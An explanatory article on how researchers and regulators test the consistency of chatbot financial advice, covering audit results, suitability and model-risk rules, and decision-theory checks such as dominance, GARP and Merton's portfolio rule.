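# Testing Whether Language Models Are Reliable Enough for Financial Decisions with Many Variables

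## The decisions at stake and what the rules ask of an adviser

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever a person writes to it. People now ask the best-known chatbots built on these models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether to repay a loan early, how much to pay into a pension, and how much of their savings to keep in stocks. Each answer depends on many facts about the person, and most of these questions have no correct answer that a tester could look up. Reliability is therefore hard to test, because testers often can't mark the advice right or wrong. Researchers have started to check instead whether a model's answers agree with one another when they should.

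### One client

Suppose Dana is 40 and earns $80,000 a year. She has $50,000 in savings, owes $12,000 on a car loan at 7% interest, and has two dependent children. She wants to retire in 25 years. She rates her willingness to take financial risk as "average", the second-lowest step on a four-step scale from none to substantial. She types all of this into a chatbot and asks what share of her savings should be in stocks, and it answers 60%.

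The model turned seven facts about Dana (age, income, savings, debt, horizon, dependants and stated risk tolerance) into one number, the recommended stock share. The rule that connects them is the model's *response function*, s = f(x₁, …, x₇), where s is the stock share and the x's are the seven facts. A robo-adviser, the older kind of online adviser, feeds questionnaire answers into a formula that someone wrote and a compliance officer can read. A language model's f was not written by anyone and is encoded in billions of numerical weights, so the practical way for an outsider to learn its shape is to submit client profiles and record the recommendations.

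If each of the seven facts can take just five values, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 different clients. A tester who starts from Dana and changes one fact at a time, which is a *one-variable test*, sees 29 of them. The tester could work out the rest of the answers from those 29 by addition only if the facts didn't *interact*, but they do. The right response to one fact can depend on the value of another. For example, a longer horizon is usually a reason to hold more stocks, but not for a client who has ruled out all risk.

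*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of seven models from five providers that used 77,014 requests and cost about $162 in fees. At that price, one pass over all 78,125 variants of Dana would cost roughly the same, though using twelve facts instead of seven would raise the bill to around half a million dollars. Knowing what to compare the 78,125 answers with is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

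### What a tester can ask of the answers

A model picks its words partly at random, and its answer can shift with a question's phrasing as well as its content. The response function is therefore more fully described as s = f(x, w, ε), where x is the facts about Dana, w is everything in the prompt that should make no difference, and ε is chance. Testers ask for four separate things, and a model can meet some but not others more easily than the word "reliable" suggests.

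*Repeatability* is how little a model's answers vary by chance when the prompt stays the same, for example when Dana sends it on Monday and again on Tuesday. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with the profiles of 200 households from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US government survey. Answers to two identical requests differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points of stock share for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 4.2 for Mistral Large 4, the least consistent of the seven models. On Dana's savings, 4.2 points is $2,100. Current models are therefore fairly repeatable when giving one-number answers to short prompts.

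*Invariance* means that the answer stays the same when only w changes. For example, Dana might write her facts as a chatty paragraph instead of a list, or the prompt might offer the possible answers from highest to lowest instead of lowest to highest. If the answer then changes from 60% to 45%, nothing about Dana explains the difference. It is hard to decide what belongs in w. Rewriting "willing to take average risks" as "I'd hate to lose what I have" changes what Dana has disclosed about herself as well as the wording, and a tester who treats it as mere rewording will record false failures.

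*Consistency* is agreement among the answers to logically related questions. If one answer is that Dana should hold 60% of her savings in stocks, the answer to "how much should I keep out of stocks?" should be 40%. A more demanding version changes one of her facts, such as having her retire in 3 years instead of 25. Under most theories of investing, her stock share should then fall, or at least not rise, so an increase to 80% would be a bad sign, even though either answer alone might seem reasonable. *Shape tests* check the direction or size of such a change, and each one needs an explicit premise about what logic or theory requires.

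*Correctness* is agreement with a standard that does not come from the model. A year's interest on $12,000 at 7% is $840, so a chatbot that answers $480 is wrong, even if it gives the same answer every time. Questions like this have an answer key, which researchers use to compute accuracy scores.

A model that answers 60% to everybody would pass the first three kinds of test, because its answers are repeatable and invariant and never move in the wrong direction. But it would be useless as an adviser, since it would give Dana and a 79-year-old widow the same portfolio. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that advice is good. Failing them is more informative. If Dana gets 40% on one day and 70% on another, chance or the phrasing of a sentence has decided where $15,000 of her $50,000 goes. That is an objection to the adviser even if both answers are defensible, which they may be if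 the range of defensible answers is at least 30 points wide.

### Why there is no answer key

Part of the difficulty is that Dana's goals are personal. Two people with the same age, income and debts can reasonably hold very different portfolios if a 20% fall would worry one of them much more than the other. Time adds to the difficulty, because Dana won't know the result of her decision for 25 years and can't repeat those years with another portfolio to compare. A bad result also would not show that the advice was bad, since stocks can do poorly for reasons that nobody could have known in 2026.

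Even if every expert agreed on one formula, it could give the same person two different "right" answers. The formula would need Dana's risk tolerance as an input, and people often report theirs differently when asked again. Bakshi and colleagues looked at 3,712 households in which the same person had answered the same four-step risk question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% had picked a different step the second time. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some of those people had presumably changed their minds. But in a separate study with a six-month gap and no crisis, about a third of the participants moved by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10.

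Testers avoid these problems by studying relations between answers. In their audit, Bakshi and colleagues assume only that a person whose circumstances and preferences have not changed should not receive very different advice, whatever the best advice is. Because this premise is modest, it supports only modest conclusions. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the right allocation and that they observed recommendations, not harm to clients.

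### How many people ask chatbots about money

Lloyds Banking Group's 2025 Consumer Digital Index found that 56% of UK adults, or about 28 million people, had used AI for financial advice in the previous 12 months, with ChatGPT the most popular choice. A survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, found that one in five UK adults was open to letting general-purpose AI tools make financial decisions for them, particularly about debt, pensions and investments. Both figures appear in ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that FCA executive director Sheldon Mills published on 6 July 2026, found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice, according to CNA's *Britain should consider regulating AI models, FCA official says*.

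These figures measure use, willingness to delegate, and trust, which are different things, so one should not be subtracted from another. Use is unsurprisingly the highest, since people can consult a tool they do not much trust. The questionnaire term "financial advice" is also loose. Someone who asked what an index fund is may have ticked the same box as someone who moved a pension on a chatbot's advice, so 28 million is better read as the number of people such advice could reach than as the number who acted on it. The Mills Review also found that few consumers knew that the protections of regulated finance do not extend to general chatbots, which bears more directly on what could go wrong.

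Firms use language models too. Mills found that British firms increasingly use customer-facing AI to handle complaints and provide investment guidance. So Dana could use the same underlying model through a regulated firm's app or a general-purpose chatbot, and the legal duties differ a great deal between the two.

### Suitability

When a regulated firm recommends an investment to Dana, the recommendation must fit her goals, her circumstances, and her willingness and capacity to bear risk. Lawyers call this duty *suitability*. Dana may be willing to gamble but, with two children and a loan to pay, lack the capacity to absorb a loss.

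In the United States, the duty depends on who is advising. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied to brokers since 2020, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile. That profile includes age, financial situation, time horizon and risk tolerance, so it overlaps heavily with Dana's seven facts. Investment advisers, who charge for advice itself, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under a 1940 statute, and the SEC reads that duty as including a duty to give suitable advice. Neither rule sets a consistency test for the adviser's answers or a numerical pass mark. Regulation Best Interest does require that a series of recommended trades not be excessive, even if each trade would pass on its own, but this requirement is aimed at brokers who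 trade too often to earn commissions, not at advisers who give the same client conflicting answers on the same facts.

Under the European Union's investment-services directive, MiFID II, and a more detailed regulation that the European Commission added in 2017, a firm must find out the client's knowledge and experience, her financial situation, including her ability to bear losses, and her objectives, including her risk tolerance. The firm must also take reasonable steps to make sure that this information is reliable, including checking that the client's statements are consistent with one another and that any risk-profiling tool is fit for purpose. A firm that advises through an automated system remains fully responsible for the assessment. The UK kept this scheme when it left the EU, and the FCA's conduct rules require the same core information.

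The law therefore explicitly requires a consistency check, but only on the information the client provides. If Dana says that she wants no risk at all and also that she hopes to triple her money by 50, the firm has to notice. No comparable rule covers the firm's recommendations, and there is no set limit on how much a recommendation may vary. Bakshi and colleagues point out that legislators had questionnaires with transparent formulas in mind. An inspector can use such a formula to work out how a different answer would have changed the portfolio, but with a language model someone has to run the test. They propose that a suitability assessment should report how far the recommendation would move if the client answered the risk question again. They offer this as an implication to test and do not claim that current rules require it.

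### Bank supervisors and the validation of models

Banks work under a second body of rules, which covers the quantitative models they use to make decisions. From 2011, the central US text was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Much writing on AI in finance still treats SR 11-7 as current.

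The new guidance does not cover language models. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out actions), on the ground that both are novel and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to cover these systems through their general risk management instead. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, repeats the exclusion and announces that the agencies will soon ask for information on how banks use AI. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, so a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

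Somebody could still apply the text to Dana's chatbot by analogy. The agencies divide validation into three parts. A check of conceptual soundness examines the model's design and assumptions. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring watches for deterioration as products, clients or markets change. Outcomes analysis is the strongest test for a credit model, because borrowers repay or default within a few years and a bank can count them. For a 25-year stock allocation, there are almost no results to compare. The agencies refer to the performance thresholds that the bank has set for itself as the pass mark.

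The superseded letter, SR 11-7, was more useful to a tester than its 2026 replacement on sensitivity analysis. In it, the agencies recommended making small changes to a model's inputs and checking that the output stays within an expected range. They added that changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions. This is close to a one-variable test followed by a test for interactions. The 2026 sections on development and validation mention comparing alternative assumptions and methods but don't include this advice.

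The OCC returned to generative AI in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that announced a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official name for artificial intelligence and implies nothing about how capable a system is. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) lists sixteen components, including testing, and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that logic, a tool that suggests 60% to Dana and leaves a human adviser to approve the suggestion needs weaker controls than a tool that buys the stocks.

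Of the US rules, this framework comes closest to including a consistency test. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC encourages testing that accounts for the possibility that a system behaves differently when given similar prompts. That covers repeatability and invariance, as defined above, but not shape tests, where the prompts differ in a fact that matters and the answer should change by a sensible amount. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary from run to run or when a supplier updates the underlying model.

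The OCC has not set a general pass mark. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may calibrate metrics and thresholds to the consequences of each use, its autonomy and how much variation the bank expects. As summarized there, monitoring covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That is a sensible approach for testers, because a model that is off by one point for most clients and by 50 for a few has a reassuring average. The framework is a non-binding guide to what an examiner might ask. Steptoe notes that the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess their own systems.

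### The EU's AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. Two of these concern personal finance. One is evaluating a person's creditworthiness, including credit scoring, except in systems that detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list. If Dana lived in Lisbon, software that decided whether she got a mortgage would count as high-risk, but telling her to put 60% of her savings into stocks would not by itself make software high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

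Those duties require a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. This means consistency over time, so a credit model could meet this requirement and still give incompatible answers to two related applications. Providers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance, and the Act sets no numbers for either.

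### General chatbots and the edge of the rules

If Dana goes straight to a general-purpose chatbot, most of what the previous pages describe no longer applies. The UK has debated this case more openly than most countries. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. This position is based on how UK law defines what regulators call the perimeter, the set of activities for which a firm needs authorisation.

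*When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, sets out the steps from financial education to advice. Financial education explains how things work, for instance what a stock fund is. Guidance helps Dana understand her options without telling her which to take. Targeted support, which the FCA introduced in April 2026, lets a firm suggest ready-made options to groups of people in similar circumstances. Advice is a personal recommendation, and telling Dana to "put 60% of your savings in stocks" based on her seven facts looks very much like advice. A chatbot can move through all of these steps in a single conversation. Yet its developer is not a financial firm and did not intend to give financial advice, Dana has not engaged anyone as an adviser, and it is unclear whether anyone is acting "by way of business", as the law requires.

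Not everyone accepts the FCA's conclusion. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, argues that it deserves serious scrutiny, while granting that there are legal complications. The main question is whether the legal test should depend on what the provider is or on what the customer receives. The case for calling the output advice is strong if the test depends on what the customer receives. If an authorised firm gave Dana the same sentence, she could well be entitled to a suitability assessment, records and a route to compensation. The activity-based tests, however, were made for people and firms who knowingly sell a service, and they fit a general text generator badly.

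Mills recommended that the FCA consider, within three to six months of his July report, whether to move the perimeter, by looking at how far people rely on general-purpose models and what harm may follow. He did not recommend moving it now. In October the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbot guidance clearer and announced plans to test how financial firms use the technology, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Dana would learn from a clearer disclaimer that she has no recourse, but the 60% would not change. The FCA has so far set no consistency test or pass mark for the makers of general chatbots.

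The lawyers at Hassans think that bringing every general-purpose model inside the regulatory perimeter would fail, because it would probably teach the models to refuse questions about money, and people who could never afford an adviser would lose most. They think leaving the rules alone would also fail, because a very widely used source of personal financial help would stay outside any protection. They suggest looking at permission that a regulator grants for defined products or customers and widens as evidence builds up. Someone would then have to decide what evidence a system must produce before anyone trusts it with a personal recommendation, and who should do the testing.

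## What logic and economic theory require of the answers

Testers have to distinguish answers that are always wrong from answers that are wrong only under certain assumptions. If a chatbot tells Dana to put 60% of her savings in stocks, 30% in bonds and 20% in cash, it has allocated 110% of her money, which is wrong under any theory of investing. If it recommends more stocks for her at 63 than at 40, most advisers would object, but the answer is right under some assumptions about her pay.

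Tests therefore fall into two classes. *Unconditional tests* apply to any adviser, whatever the client wants or the adviser believes about markets. *Conditional tests* apply only under certain assumptions about the client or the market, so a model may fail one because it used different assumptions.

### Tests that bind any adviser

The simplest unconditional test is whether the shares of a portfolio sum to 100%, as they must if the categories cover everything and don't overlap. A total of 110% is possible if Dana borrows to invest, but then the answer has to mention the borrowing.

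The other unconditional tests come from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ranked the principles behind the standard theory of risky choice by how hard they are to reject. They called invariance and dominance essential. They thought transitivity "could be questioned", and many theorists had already rejected a fourth principle, cancellation.

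Their account of invariance helps decide what counts as mere wording. Two descriptions belong to the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as the same. A tester who is unsure whether "average risks" and "I'd hate to lose what I have" are equivalent can therefore show both to people like Dana and ask. Listing her facts in another order and writing her $50,000 as 5 million cents are easy cases, and neither should change the recommended share. Converting the sum to euros is harder, because a profile in euros suggests that Dana lives in Europe, with different taxes and a different pension. The prompt has to specify her country for a change of currency to be a valid test.

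People fail invariance tests too. When researchers described the results of two lung cancer treatments by how many patients died instead of how many survived, the share of respondents who preferred radiation to surgery rose from 18% to 44%. Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

*Dominance* is the rule that an adviser must not choose an option if another is at least as good in every circumstance and better in at least one. If two funds hold the same stocks on the same terms and one charges 0.1% a year while the other charges 0.5%, no fact about Dana can justify the more expensive fund. A stronger version, *first-order stochastic dominance*, depends only on the odds of each payoff. Option A dominates option B if, for every sum z, the chance of getting at least z is no lower with A than with B, and for some z it is higher. For example, a bet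 that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads dominates one that pays $9 if it lands tails, even though the second bet pays more when the coin lands tails.

The stronger version requires that Dana care only about amounts and odds. That is reasonable for coin tosses but not always for real-life decisions. At equal odds, $9,000 that arrives if she loses her job may be worth more to her than $10,000 that arrives if she keeps it. Where the requirement is reasonable, economists hold firmly to the principle. According to *Ever since Allais*, a study of choice under risk, theorists have modified their theories to avoid violating it. For example, Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 version of prospect theory corrected the violations that their 1979 version allowed.

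An adviser can break dominance without giving a single answer that looks bad. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% chose gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the experimenters showed people the totals, everybody picked the better pair.

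Dana could run into the same problem if she asks about her savings on Monday and her loan on Tuesday. If the two answers together leave $12,000 in an account that pays 4% while she owes $12,000 at 7%, she loses $360 a year. This isn't quite a violation of dominance, because she can use her savings in an emergency but can't use money she has already put toward the loan. But a tester who reads the two answers separately will miss the trade-off.

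*Transitivity* means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An adviser who violates it can lead a client through a cycle of trades that loses money each time, which economists call a money pump. Suppose Dana owns fund A, and the chatbot tells her to switch from A to B, later from B to C, and then from C back to A. If each switch costs $20, she ends up with the fund she started with and $60 less.

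Critics of transitivity argue that the value of an option can depend on what it is compared with. If Dana would regret missing a gain in B but not one in C, she can feel differently about A depending on which of the two she compares it with. In the early 1980s, theorists including David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built theories that allow this. The idea is plausible as a description of people but weaker as a defence of advice, since the client pays the $60.

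*Monotonicity* means that raising one input never moves the answer in the wrong direction. A test of it can belong to either class. If the changed fact only makes an option better, the test is unconditional. For example, dominance and transitivity together imply that a model that recommends a fund must still recommend it after its fee is cut. If the changed fact is about the client, such as her age, the right direction depends on theory.

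In symbols, a recommended stock share f rises monotonically with fact xᵢ if

f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≥ f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) whenever xᵢ′ > xᵢ,

for *every* setting x₋ᵢ of the other facts. With Dana's seven facts at five values each, that is 62,500 comparisons between neighbouring values of one fact. A one-variable test that starts from her own profile makes four of them.

### Contradictions among purchases

A tester learns more per question by giving the model a budget and a list of prices and asking how much of each good to buy than by asking it to compare two options. The tester then repeats the question at other prices. The goods can be groceries, or they can be assets that pay out in different circumstances, in which case the task is a small portfolio problem.

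Each purchase reveals something about the buyer's ranking. Write pₜ for the prices in round t, xₜ for the bundle that the model bought, and pₜ·x for the cost of any bundle x at those prices. If pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, the model could have afforded xₛ and took xₜ instead, so economists say that xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ. If a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ is *revealed preferred* to xₛ. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) is the condition that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ,

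pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

If the purchases rank xₜ at least as high as xₛ, the buyer must not have picked xₛ in a round when xₜ was strictly cheaper.

Two purchases are enough to violate this requirement. Suppose good 1 costs $1 and good 2 costs $2 in one round, and the model buys 2 units of good 1 and 4 of good 2. In the next round the prices are swapped, and the model buys 4 units of good 1 and 2 of good 2.

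| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | $10 | $8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | $8 | $10 | (4, 2) |

In the first round the model paid $10 for (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost $8, so it must rank (2, 4) higher. In the second round it paid $10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost $8, which implies the opposite ranking. No fixed ranking in which more is better fits both purchases. If the model had instead bought (4, 2) in the first round and (2, 4) in the second, spending $8 each time, its choices would have been consistent, because the other bundle would have cost $10, more than it spent.

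Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is some utility function, a rule that gives each bundle a score, under which every purchase was the highest-scoring bundle within the budget. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) sets out this result, which economists call *Afriat's theorem*. The theorem excludes functions that make every choice trivially optimal, such as one that scores all bundles equally. If any acceptable function fits the purchases, then so does one that rises with every good and is concave, so it never favours an extreme bundle over an average of equally good ones.

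The result depends on the ranking staying the same between rounds. If the tester changes the client's circumstances halfway through, a contradiction may be a sensible reaction to new facts. The choice of budgets also matters. If the budget doubles while prices stay the same, the larger purchase was not affordable under the smaller budget, so any pair of answers passes.

### How large a contradiction is

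A GARP test gives only a pass or fail, but a tester usually wants to know how severe a failure is. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures this with a number between 0 and 1. The calculation multiplies every budget by a factor e before comparing bundles, so xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ). Lowering e removes comparisons and eventually breaks every contradictory chain. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example above, each rejected bundle cost $8 when the model spent $10. At any e above 0.8, both rejected bundles still cost less than the shrunken budgets, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 they cost exactly as much as the shrunken budgets, so the strict preferences disappear and the index is 0.8.

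In this example, swapping the purchases would have bought the same two bundles for $16 instead of $20, so the index of 0.8 matches a waste of 20%. That match depends on the symmetry of the numbers. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) constructs a pair of purchases with the same index in which the swap saves 35%. He also asks what goal the buyer is supposed to have wasted money pursuing, given that no utility function fits the choices.

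*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index by interpreting it more carefully. An index of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, every purchase is "80% cost-efficient", so the buyer could not have got a bundle that scores better on that function while spending 20% less. Echenique accepts that wording but objects to looser claims about waste and to using the index to rank buyers.

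The ranking problem matters to anyone comparing two chatbots. In another of his examples, one buyer spends 10% of her budget on the first good in nine rounds and 90% in the tenth, while a second buyer alternates between 10% and 90% from round to round. Both score 0.8 because the index measures how severe the worst contradiction is, not how often the buyer changes course. A model that lapses once in ten conversations can therefore get the same score as one that lapses in half of them.

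Round-number prices can also create ties that keep the index from detecting a GARP violation. Suppose the model buys (2, 2) when both prices are $1, and (3, 1) when the prices are $2 and $1. Both bundles cost $4 at the first prices, while at the second (2, 2) costs $6 and (3, 1) costs $7. These choices violate GARP, but the index is 1, a perfect score, because the tie disappears as soon as the budgets shrink at all. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties almost surely.

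A score also needs a benchmark. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 such budget problems each. The adults averaged about 0.88, while simulated buyers who chose at random on each budget averaged about 0.66. An index of 0.8 would be closer to the adults' average than to the random buyers' on that set of problems, but could mean something else on an easier set. Among adults who ran their household's finances, a one-standard-deviation higher score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. This is decent evidence that the score reflects a broader skill in people, but whether it does so in a language model has to be checked, because skills that occur together in people may not occur together in a model.

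### Consistent and still bad

As Choi and colleagues point out, GARP requires only a complete and transitive ranking and does not specify what is reasonable to maximize. A model can therefore satisfy GARP while making unreasonable choices. Suppose it has $10 to spend on two assets whose payoffs depend on a fair coin. The first pays $1 per unit if the coin lands heads, and the second pays $1 per unit if it lands tails. A model that always puts all its money into the first asset satisfies GARP, even when the second is cheaper.

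When the first asset costs $2 and the second $1, the model spends its $10 on five units of the first, which gives it an even chance of receiving $5. Ten units of the second would have cost the same and given it an even chance of $10. The model's choice is therefore stochastically dominated, and no attitude to risk can justify it. Yet the model passes GARP with an index of 1 at any set of prices, because all its purchases maximize one utility function, the number of units of the first asset.

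A tester can catch this model with one extra assumption, that Dana doesn't care which side of the coin pays her, since heads and tails are equally likely. If the model buys (5, 0) at prices (2, 1), then (0, 5) should be an equally good choice for her at prices (1, 2). Adding that mirror image to the data produces a contradiction, because each bundle costs $5 in the round where the model spent $10 on the other. The index falls from 1 to 0.5.

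Adding assumptions about how a person chooses makes the test stricter. *Expected utility* is the theory that a person scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest total. According to Echenique's survey, a risk-averse person who follows this theory holds more of an asset that pays in one circumstance than of an asset that pays in another only if the first circumstance is more likely or its asset is cheaper. The exact comparison uses each asset's price divided by the probability that it pays. If heads has a probability of 2/3 and its asset costs $2, while tails has a probability of 1/3 and its asset costs $1, both ratios equal 3, and she should hold equal amounts of each.

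The tests here are conditional on accepting expected utility, which depends on cancellation, the principle that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which both options pay the same. Many theorists gave up this principle after Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg produced famous counterexamples. One reason was that people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which expected utility rules out. An adviser who steers Dana away from a gamble because nobody knows the odds would fail a strict expected-utility test, but many economists would agree with the adviser.

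### Merton's rule

Financial advice needs more than coins, and the usual starting point for a stock share is a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969:

stock share = premium / (risk aversion × variance).

The premium is how much more the client expects stocks to return than a safe asset. The variance is the square of the yearly volatility of stocks. Risk aversion is a number, higher for more cautious people. A client with $50,000 and a risk aversion of 5 would pay about $1,200 to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $5,000, and one with a risk aversion of 2.5 would pay about $600.

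The formula balances two terms. If s is the stock share, π the premium, γ risk aversion and σ volatility, then holding stocks is worth approximately

sπ − ½γs²σ²

a year to the client as a sure return on top of the safe one. This is a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that she would accept in place of the gamble. The first term is the extra return she expects and the second is a deduction for risk. The deduction grows with the square of s, so each additional point of stocks costs more than the last. The total peaks where π = γsσ², which gives Merton's rule.

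With a premium of 5% and volatility of 20% (a variance of 0.04), a client with risk aversion of 5 should hold 0.05/(5 × 0.04), or 25%, in stocks, and one with risk aversion of 2.5 should hold 50%. For the first client, holding five percentage points more or less than the best share costs 0.025% a year, or $12.50 on $50,000. Holding 25 points too much costs 0.625%, or about $312, and cancels the entire benefit of owning stocks. Under this theory, small errors in a model's answers do little harm, but the loss grows more than proportionally with the size of the error.

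The client's age and horizon don't appear in the formula. Merton and Paul Samuelson both reached this conclusion in 1969 for an investor whose risk aversion does not change with wealth, who has no future earnings from work, and whose investments have the same odds every year regardless of past returns. Such a client should hold the same share in stocks with 25 years left as with 3. Merton and Samuelson would dispute a test that requires the share to fall as retirement approaches, and a model that answers 25% in both cases would be following their theory correctly.

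### Adding future earnings

Most people who ask a chatbot about money do have pay to come, and pay is a form of wealth. Suppose that a client has savings W and can count on future earnings that are worth H today. If those earnings are as safe as a government bond, she already holds a large safe asset. She should apply Merton's percentage to everything she has, W + H, but can buy the stocks only with her savings. If she can't borrow, the right share of savings is

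s = min{1, π/(γσ²) × (1 + H/W)}.

The table gives the result for three levels of risk aversion.

| Future earnings | Risk aversion 10 | Risk aversion 5 | Risk aversion 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Equal to savings | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Three times savings | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For a client with earnings worth three times her savings and a risk aversion of 5, a quarter of her total wealth equals all of her savings, so the share is 100%. At a risk aversion of 2.5, the formula gives 200%, but without borrowing the share stays at 100%. Halving risk aversion should therefore raise the recommendation by 25 points for the client with no earnings, by 50 points for the one whose earnings match her savings, and not at all for the one whose earnings are worth three times her savings. As earnings grow relative to savings, the effect of risk tolerance on the correct answer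 first increases and then decreases.

So a tester who measures the right response for a pensioner and requires the same 25 points for every client will fail a correct model. A weaker test, that a more risk-tolerant client should never get fewer stocks, holds in all three rows, but the model that answers 60% for everyone also passes it.

The horizon rule now has a justification. The share falls as Dana works because her future earnings shrink relative to her savings. The middle column, read from bottom to top, shows it falling from 100% to 50% to 25% for a client with risk aversion of 5.

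If her pay rises and falls with the stock market, the direction reverses, and she should hold more stocks as she ages. Suppose she works at an investment bank and her future earnings, again three times her savings, behave exactly like stocks. With risk aversion of 5, she wants a quarter of her total wealth in stocks, but her future earnings already give her three quarters. She should put none of her savings in stocks now and 25% when she retires. A model that recommended more stocks for her at 63 than at 40 would be right, but a tester who had left out her occupation would mark it wrong.

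The safe-pay example also shows how much the assumptions matter. If Dana's $80,000 a year were safe for 25 years, it would be worth about $1.6 million today at a 2% interest rate, more than 30 times her savings. The formula would then put all her savings in stocks unless her risk aversion were above about 40, far higher than economists usually assume. Few advisers would accept that, mostly because they don't think anyone's pay is that safe.

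Her debt also affects the answer. If safe savings pay 2% and stocks carry a 5% premium, she can expect a 7% return from stocks, with risk. Repaying her 7% car loan earns the same return without risk. Stocks therefore offer no premium over repaying the loan, so the theory implies that, taxes and emergencies aside, she should repay it in full before buying any stocks.

Each conditional test thus needs its assumption written beside it.

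| Test | What it assumes | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon, no more stocks | Safe pay that runs out, or good and bad years for stocks that even out over time | A client whose pay follows the stock market |
| Shorter horizon, strictly fewer stocks | The same, with the limit on borrowing not in force | Merton and Samuelson, for a client without pay |
| More willing to take risk, no fewer stocks | A positive stock premium, and the capacity to bear losses | An adviser whose client could not afford the loss |
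| Same share for small and large savings | Risk aversion that does not depend on wealth, no pay to come and no fixed sum to protect | An adviser who sets aside an emergency fund first |

### Proposals to build the theorems into evaluation and training

In 2026 economists began to propose applying such theorems directly to AI models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) starts from the fact that, in results like Afriat's, choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-defined objective explains them. If a model's choices satisfy the axiom, then no further test of the same data can reject the model for irrationality. A tester can check this without knowing the correct answers, using only the model's replies to invented problems, which a computer can generate in any quantity.

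Andrews's procedure generates the problems, collects the answers, and computes a penalty that is zero when the answers are coherent. The penalty can be used as an evaluation score or as a *regularization* term, which is added to the training objective to push a model toward coherent answers while other training signals shape what it says. Andrews works out three versions.

One requirement is that a model's stated probabilities obey the laws of probability. If a model puts the chance that stocks rise next year at 70% and the chance that they don't at 40%, someone who bets against both claims at those odds makes money whatever happens. Andrews's penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which is 5 cents here. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities meet the requirement.

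Another test uses purchases the model makes from budgets, with 1 − CCEI as the penalty. The model that bought (2, 4) and (4, 2) would receive a penalty of 0.2. Existing models have little room to improve on easy versions of this test, because GPT-3.5 already averaged a CCEI above 0.997 on two-good budgets in 2023. Andrews expects the penalty to be more useful with more goods and more budgets.

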